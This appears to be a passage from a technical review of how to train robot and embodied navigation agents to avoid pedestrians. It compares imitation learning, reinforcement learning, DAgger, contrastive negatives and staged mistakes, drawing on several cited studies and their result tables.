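A replayed walker's path counts as a success if it has no collision under the simulator's rules. By that standard the human experts fail on 28% of clips, and a perfect copy of them would too. The imitating student's success rate is 36 points lower than that of the student trained by reinforcement learning. The walkers themselves are about 19 points behind the reinforcement-learning student, and the imitating student lost the other 17 in copying them. A better training method, such as that of Han and colleagues, might recover some of the 17 points, but copying the walkers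 more closely can't recover the 19.

Starting with imitation did not help reinforcement learning either, although human demonstrations gave it the best start in object search. The difference may arise because the agent in object search was rewarded only for success, while the student here is also rewarded along the way.

### How a safe walk becomes a collision

The walkers are unlikely to have bumped into someone in a fifth of their clips. Wang and colleagues don't explain the 72%, but one reason may be how the simulator models bodies. The robot is a rectangle 0.7 m long and 0.5 m wide, and each pedestrian is a 0.25 m disc. If 0.25 m is the radius, the robot hits anyone whose centre is less than 0.6 m ahead of its own. Two people with bodies about 0.3 m deep can walk one behind the other with their centres 0.6 m apart and still have 0.3 m between them. People can also turn sideways to fit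 through a gap, which this robot can't do because it always faces the way it is driving.

Errors in reconstructing the scene probably contribute as well. In 7% of clips the walker's path collides with something other than a pedestrian, and few of those collisions can have really happened.

The pedestrians' fixed movements cause another problem for the student. In an exact replay, anyone who stepped aside for the walker steps aside at the right moment. But if the student arrives a second later, that pedestrian may already have stepped back and won't move again. A small timing error can therefore cause a collision that a real pedestrian would have prevented.

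In one test, the student trained by reinforcement learning collided with pedestrians on 4.4% of trips when the pedestrians repeated their recorded movements. The rate fell to 1.8% when they followed a social-force model, in which people steer away from each other and from the robot, and was 4.1% when a neural network predicted their reactions. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test for the imitating student, so we don't know how many of its collisions real people would have prevented by reacting.

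SCAND avoids the body-size problem because its demonstrators drove the robot itself. With walking videos, a designer could discard the clips that lead to collisions when replayed, but the study reports no attempt to do this.

### Recorded people were more useful as pedestrians than as experts

Wang and colleagues also changed one part of the reinforcement learning at a time. All these students took the same test, with pedestrians repeating their recorded movements:

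| Change to the training | Success (%) | Pedestrian collisions (%) | Seconds per trip within 1.2 m of someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| Half the videos | 88.2 | 5.0 | 0.24 |
| A quarter of the videos | 81.8 | 13.5 | 0.28 |
| Pedestrians follow the social-force model | 75.6 | 21.1 | 0.44 |
| A neural network predicts the pedestrians | 90.0 | 5.7 | 0.34 |
| Penalty for being near people | 85.0 | 11.5 | 0.42 |
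| Map covers only a 90° view ahead | 88.9 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| Starting positions not varied | 90.4 | 5.4 | 0.58 |
| Map divided into squares, not angles | 89.7 | 5.4 | 0.39 |

Replacing the recorded pedestrians with the social-force model in training raised pedestrian collisions from 4.4% to 21.1%. Part of the increase might come from the student getting used to people who make way and then meeting people who don't. That can't explain all of it, because this student also collided more often when the test pedestrians followed the social-force model, on 7.6% of trips compared with 1.8% for the student trained with recorded people.

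The advantage also held on a real four-legged robot. The student trained with recorded pedestrians succeeded on 19 of 20 trips, compared with 15 for the one trained with predicted pedestrians and 8 for a standard planner. The planner treated people as obstacles without considering their speed, so it often reacted late. The researchers did not test the imitating student on the robot.

Videos of people helped make the agent safer, mainly by showing it how pedestrians move, but the agent learned how to avoid them on its own.

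### Two attempts to add caution

The penalty for being near people was meant to make the student more careful. At each 0.1-second step, the student lost 0.1 points if it was within 0.45 m of someone, with the penalty shrinking to zero at 1.2 m. But pedestrian collisions rose from 4.4% to 11.5%, success fell to 85.0%, and the student spent more than twice as long close to people.

Wang and colleagues don't explain this result. Only about 1% of the student's trips ran out of time, so it didn't simply freeze. Its successful routes were slightly more direct than those of the student without the penalty, so it didn't take long detours either. Penalizing every step near a person might encourage a robot to hurry past instead of waiting for them to move on. However, the study reports only one result for each change, and the time spent near people varies widely even between students with identical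 rewards.

The other attempt discouraged the robot from driving on ground the camera had not seen. The researchers marked this ground on the student's map and subtracted up to 0.05 points for each step the robot spent on it. The robot's travel on unseen ground fell from 14.4% to 12.7% of its total distance, and its success rate fell from 91.4% to 87.4%.

This test can show the drawbacks of caution but hardly any of its benefits. The simulator treats unseen ground as free of obstacles and includes only pedestrians the camera recorded, so a robot that drives into an unseen area can't hit a wall or person that might have been there. On a real street, avoiding such areas could prevent collisions that the simulator doesn't count.

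### Using human behaviour as a hint

Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Agent Navigation using Knowledge Distillation*, treat pedestrians as imperfect experts from the start. A recording covers only a few of the situations an agent may meet, and it shows only one of the ways a person might have handled each. They first trained an imitator on the paths of 300 pedestrians on a campus. They then trained a new student by reinforcement learning and gave it a small bonus for acting like the imitator:

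$$r_{\text{human}} = 0.02\,e^{-0.85\,\|a - f(o)\|}$$

Here $a$ is the velocity the student chose and $f(o)$ is the velocity the imitator would choose in the same situation. The published formula omits the minus sign, but without it the bonus would grow as the student behaved less like a person. An exact match earns 0.02 points per step, and a difference of 0.5 m/s earns about 0.013. Heading for the goal at normal walking speed earns up to 0.08, and there are separate rewards for arrivals and collisions, so the student can deviate from human behaviour when copying it would cause problems.

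The researchers tested groups of 20 or 24 simulated agents that had to cross a circle, a corridor or a square. This table gives the share of agents that reached their goals in the groups of 24:

| Method | Circle | Corridor | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of pedestrians | 23% | 59% | 58% |
| Collision-avoidance planner | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 96% | 92% | 88% |
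| Reinforcement learning with the human bonus | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The imitator did worst everywhere, but its behaviour was still useful as guidance. The rewards in the last two rows also differ in other ways, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference in their results. In a separate test on the circle, using the human bonus without the reward for heading to the goal gave worse results than using both.

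The planner did slightly better than the best student in the corridor and the square, so human data did not always give better results than a good planner. The recorded pedestrians also came so close to one another that Xu and Karamouzas modelled each as a disc with a radius of only 10 cm. A robot half a metre wide would have hit people on some of those paths. All the agents in a test followed the same policy, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would work around others who move unexpectedly.

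## How much does correcting the student add to choosing the expert?

Two students of the same campus driver differed sixfold in how often they collided, so safety depends on more than the choice of expert. A designer can also change how the student learns from the same expert, either by having the expert label the student's own mistakes, as in DAgger, or by also training on examples of collisions, which a careful expert rarely provides.

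### Adding DAgger to one navigation agent

Dong and colleagues tested such changes on HA-VLN-CMA, an agent that combines the instruction with colour and depth images and uses a recurrent network to pick each action. At each step of DAgger training, their continuous simulator moves the people and carries out the student's action, such as moving forward 25 cm or turning 15 degrees. If the student collides with someone, the simulator puts the student back where it was before the action. The expert then labels the student's current state.

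Dong and colleagues report results for a basic version of the agent, a version marked "DA" and a full version marked "+DA +EV". They never define these abbreviations, which almost certainly stand for DAgger and environmental dropout, the two techniques in their description of the agent. Environmental dropout hides some of the visual information during training to imitate a blocked view.

| Version | TCR, seen | CR, seen | SR, seen | TCR, unseen | SR, unseen | TCR, test | CR, test |
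|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 63.09 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 47.06 | 0.07 | 47.55 | 0.76 |
| With DAgger | 17.45 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 27.25 | 0.09 | 28.33 | 0.69 |
| With DAgger and dropout | 3.34 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 9.23 | 0.72 |

The test set has 3,408 instructions in 18 further buildings that the agent never trained in.

Dong and colleagues don't say which expert supplied the DAgger labels. The most likely candidate is the shortest-path planner they use to mark the correct routes. Elsewhere they describe an A\*-based planner that also accounts for moving people, so it is unclear how cautious the expert was. All three versions presumably used the same expert, in which case the differences between them come from the training method. In the appendix, they also mention reinforcement learning but don't say whether every version used it.

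### Why repeated collisions fall and first collisions remain

In seen buildings, the two additions cut the total collision rate by a factor of 19, but the collision rate only fell from 0.77 to 0.60. Dividing the total collision rate by the collision rate gives the lowest possible average number of collisions on a trip that has any, which is 82 for the basic version, 29 with DAgger and 5.6 with both additions. The students still walk into someone on most of the trips that people affect, but they do it far fewer times per trip.

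The simulator makes such repetition easy. After a collision, the student is back where it was, with nearly the same view as before, so it is likely to pick the same action again. If it repeats the collision with probability $p$ each time, the average number of collisions on that trip is

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

An average of 82 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.988, and 5.6 to about 0.82. So a student that still repeats its mistake four times out of five can have a total collision rate about 15 times lower than one that nearly always repeats it. The collision rate does not depend on $p$.

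DAgger is well suited to reducing $p$, because the expert shows the student what to do after walking into someone. Pham's collision guard had a similar effect when it blocked steps that had already failed. Preventing the first collision is harder, because the student has to detect the person in time.

### Did the student learn about people?

Dong and colleagues also trained the three versions in empty buildings and then tested them among people. From their figures, we can calculate how much each addition reduced the total collision rate:

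| Trained | Tested in | Fall with DAgger | Further fall with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| with people | seen buildings | 72% | 81% |
| with people | unseen buildings | 42% | 70% |
| with people | test buildings | 40% | 67% |
| without people | seen buildings | 41% | 21% |
| without people | unseen buildings | 40% | 15% |
| without people | test buildings | 41% | 13% |

In new buildings, DAgger reduced collisions by about 40% whether or not the training included people. A student trained in empty buildings can't have learned from its expert how to avoid people, so most of what DAgger added was probably more general, such as turning away when a step fails. Collisions fell more in buildings seen in training, which may be partly because the student learned where particular people stand.

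Dropout shows the opposite pattern, with a much larger effect when training included people. It may have helped the student notice partly hidden people, but then the collision rate should also have fallen, and it rose slightly on the test set. Dong and colleagues tested dropout only in combination with DAgger, so its effect alone is unknown, and they give only one result per version.

### Is correction worth more than a better expert?

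In Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison, changing the expert changed the total collision rate by at most 0.03. DAgger's effect here looks far larger, but the 2024 simulator doesn't put the agent back in front of the person, so there were fewer repeated collisions to remove. This difference between simulators affects the collision rate less. DAgger lowered the collision rate by 16 points in seen buildings and 7 points on the test set, whereas switching to the cautious expert raised it by 11 points in seen buildings and lowered it by 2 points in unseen ones. DAgger raised success by 12 points in seen buildings, but only by 2 points in unseen buildings and 1 point on the test set.

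A fair comparison would change the expert and the training method separately within one study, as Yokoyama and colleagues did for object search. Replacing behaviour cloning with DAgger added 8.3 points to the success rate with the shortest-path expert and 7.0 with the exploring one. Switching to the exploring expert added slightly less, 6.0 points under behaviour cloning and 4.7 under DAgger. Making both changes added 13 points, nearly the sum of their separate effects.

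Correcting the student adds much less when the student can't see what the expert's actions depend on, as in the drone test by Messikommer and colleagues, where DAgger barely helped. Nobody appears to have run a matching test for indoor navigation around people, which would train students on the shortest-path expert and the cautious expert, each with and without DAgger.

### Showing the student where a collision would be

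A student can also learn about danger without practising among people. *Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020) left the demonstrations unchanged and added artificial examples of what to avoid.

Their student turns the recent movements of everyone nearby into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. A second network turns a possible future position of the robot into another vector. Training pulls the first vector towards the vector for the position where the expert went, and pushes it away from the vectors for positions where the robot would have hit someone. These negative examples are eight points in a circle around each pedestrian's future position, 0.6 m away in the navigation test. With five pedestrians, that makes 40 negatives for each future moment.

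For one such moment, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{\,q \cdot k^+/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\,q \cdot k_n/\tau}}$$

Here $q$ is the vector for the situation, $k^+$ the vector for the expert's position and $k_n$ the vectors for the negatives. The product $q \cdot k$ measures similarity, from −1 to 1, and the constant $\tau$ is 0.1. If the situation is equally similar to all 41 positions, the loss is about 3.7. If the similarity is 0.8 for the expert's position and 0.3 for every negative, the loss is about 0.24. The student still learns its actions by copying the expert. The extra loss has a weight of 0.1 and only changes how the student represents the situation.

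The test used a simulated robot that had to cross a space with five pedestrians. The expert was an existing navigation policy, which supplied 5,000 demonstrations:

| Training | Trips with a collision | Time to goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 11.1% ± 1.5 | 10.31 s | 0.28 |
| With random positions as negatives | 18.6% ± 4.7 | 10.32 s | 0.24 |
| With positions near people as negatives | 3.4% ± 1.4 | 10.33 s | 0.32 |

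Collisions fell by 69% with the same expert, the same demonstrations and almost the same travel time, so the student didn't become safer by moving more slowly. Random negatives made the student worse, perhaps because they penalise positions that would have been safe. The ± figures appear to show the variation between ten saved versions of a student, so separate training runs might vary more.

The student also had to learn about danger early enough. Negative examples only one step ahead gave no improvement, with collisions on 11.2% of trips, while negative examples three steps ahead reduced collisions to 5.8% of trips. Using negative examples from all four of the next steps gave the best result.

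The negatives also partly replaced demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations, the ordinary student collided on 29% of trips, while the student with negatives collided about as rarely as an ordinary student with 5,000. This is encouraging for indoor navigation, where few steps teach a student to avoid people. But the student in this test received the exact positions of all the pedestrians. A student with a camera could use the same loss, since a simulator can supply people's future positions, but artificial examples can't help it recognise a person it has no sign of.

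### Pushing the expert off course

Another way to produce examples of recovery is to disturb the expert while it is in control. In *SAFER*, a study of simulated driving, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method called DART that does this. The agent carries out the expert's action plus a random error, but the training data keeps the action the expert intended:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = a_{\text{expert}} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{label} = a_{\text{expert}}$$

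Suppose an expert always passes people at a distance of 1.2 m. Its ordinary demonstrations never show what to do at 0.8 m. If a random error pushes the expert to 0.8 m, its next action steers away, and the student can learn from that correction. Unlike the motor noise of Song and colleagues, these random errors change only the situations in the demonstrations and leave the expert unchanged.

Noise injection doesn't put a half-trained student in control, so it could be easier to use with a human driver. However, random errors may not resemble the student's own. For example, a student that fails to notice a person will head straight for them, and small random pushes seldom reproduce that. Qu and colleagues also point out that neither DAgger nor DART shows the consequences of driving badly.

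### Learning from staged mistakes

SAFER addresses this by staging mistakes in the driving simulator CARLA. About half of its original training data comes from 13 partly trained drivers, with random errors added to some of their actions. In other episodes, the expert drives, but a script sometimes holds the throttle when the expert would brake, only if the expert could still stop in time afterwards. Episodes continue until a violation or another failure, and the expert labels every state. The data contains 30,566 collisions.

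One part of the system copies the expert's labels, including those for states that only a bad driver would reach. This resembles DAgger, except that other drivers, rather than the student, make the mistakes. A second part, the world model, predicts the next 1.6 seconds under a proposed sequence of actions. Every tenth of a second, a planner compares many sequences, penalizes each for its predicted risk of collision, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

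The next table shows the effect of adding each part, on 76 routes with three random seeds. The driving score runs from 0 to 1:

| Controller | Driving score | Route completion | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the expert's labels | 0.65 | 92.1% | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Planner without the collision penalty | 0.62 | 96.5% | 20.6 | 31.7 |
| Planner with the collision penalty | 0.70 | 97.8% | 12.7 | 28.3 |
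| After learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 96.7% | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| After retraining on more pedestrian encounters | 0.80 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 16.0 |

The imitator hit pedestrians often, even though it had labels for recovering from mistakes and received the same bird's-eye view as its expert. Part of the problem may be the expert, which had 1,669 collisions in about 278 hours when it drove undisturbed to collect data, or one every ten minutes. An expert's corrections can't teach a student to avoid collisions that the expert can't avoid.

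Predicting consequences did not help by itself either. The planner became safer for pedestrians only when it also penalised plans for their predicted risk. Further training on a million steps of its own driving, without more expert labels, made collisions rarer still. This training improved the system's driving score in the towns where it trained, but not in two towns absent from the training data. Similarly, DAgger improved success indoors mainly in familiar buildings.

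The last row adds 6.5 million steps of data, including scenes in which pedestrians step into the car's path. Pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third, but the share of trips on which the car got stuck rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, so some of the trade-off between safety and reaching the goal returned. Qu and colleagues don't report a version without staged mistakes, so we can't tell how much those mistakes contributed.

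The recorded outcomes may matter more than the expert's advice. DreamerV3, an existing method that learns from rewards inside a world model, was trained on the same extended data without the expert's labels. It hit pedestrians 1.1 times per 100 km, compared with 5.5 for SAFER, and its driving score of 0.82 was not significantly different from SAFER's. However, it still relied partly on the expert, because it used part of the expert's network to interpret its input.

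### Why a penalty for hitting people may not be enough

Li and colleagues tried learning from outcomes indoors with VLN-DT, the agent they trained on random walks. Rewarding it only for getting closer to the target led to inefficient routes and more collisions. Adding a penalty for moving the wrong way modestly improved its success and collision rates. A further penalty for colliding with people made no significant difference.

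One reason may be VLN-DT's single target, a total reward of 5, which very different trips can reach:

| Trip | Steps towards the goal | Collisions | Final stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after two collisions | 4 × 1 | 2 × −2 | +5 | 5 |
| Misses the goal without colliding | 10 × 1 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Requesting a total of 5 therefore doesn't specify that the network should avoid people. A designer could instead give the network a separate collision target of zero.

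The training data may be a bigger obstacle. Random walks contain many collisions but few trips that go around a person and continue to the goal, so the agent has few good examples to select from. SAFER's data includes competent driving as well as mistakes. A penalty can also fail even when the agent is free to practise. The agent trained by reinforcement learning on walking videos collided more often after its designers penalised it for being near people.
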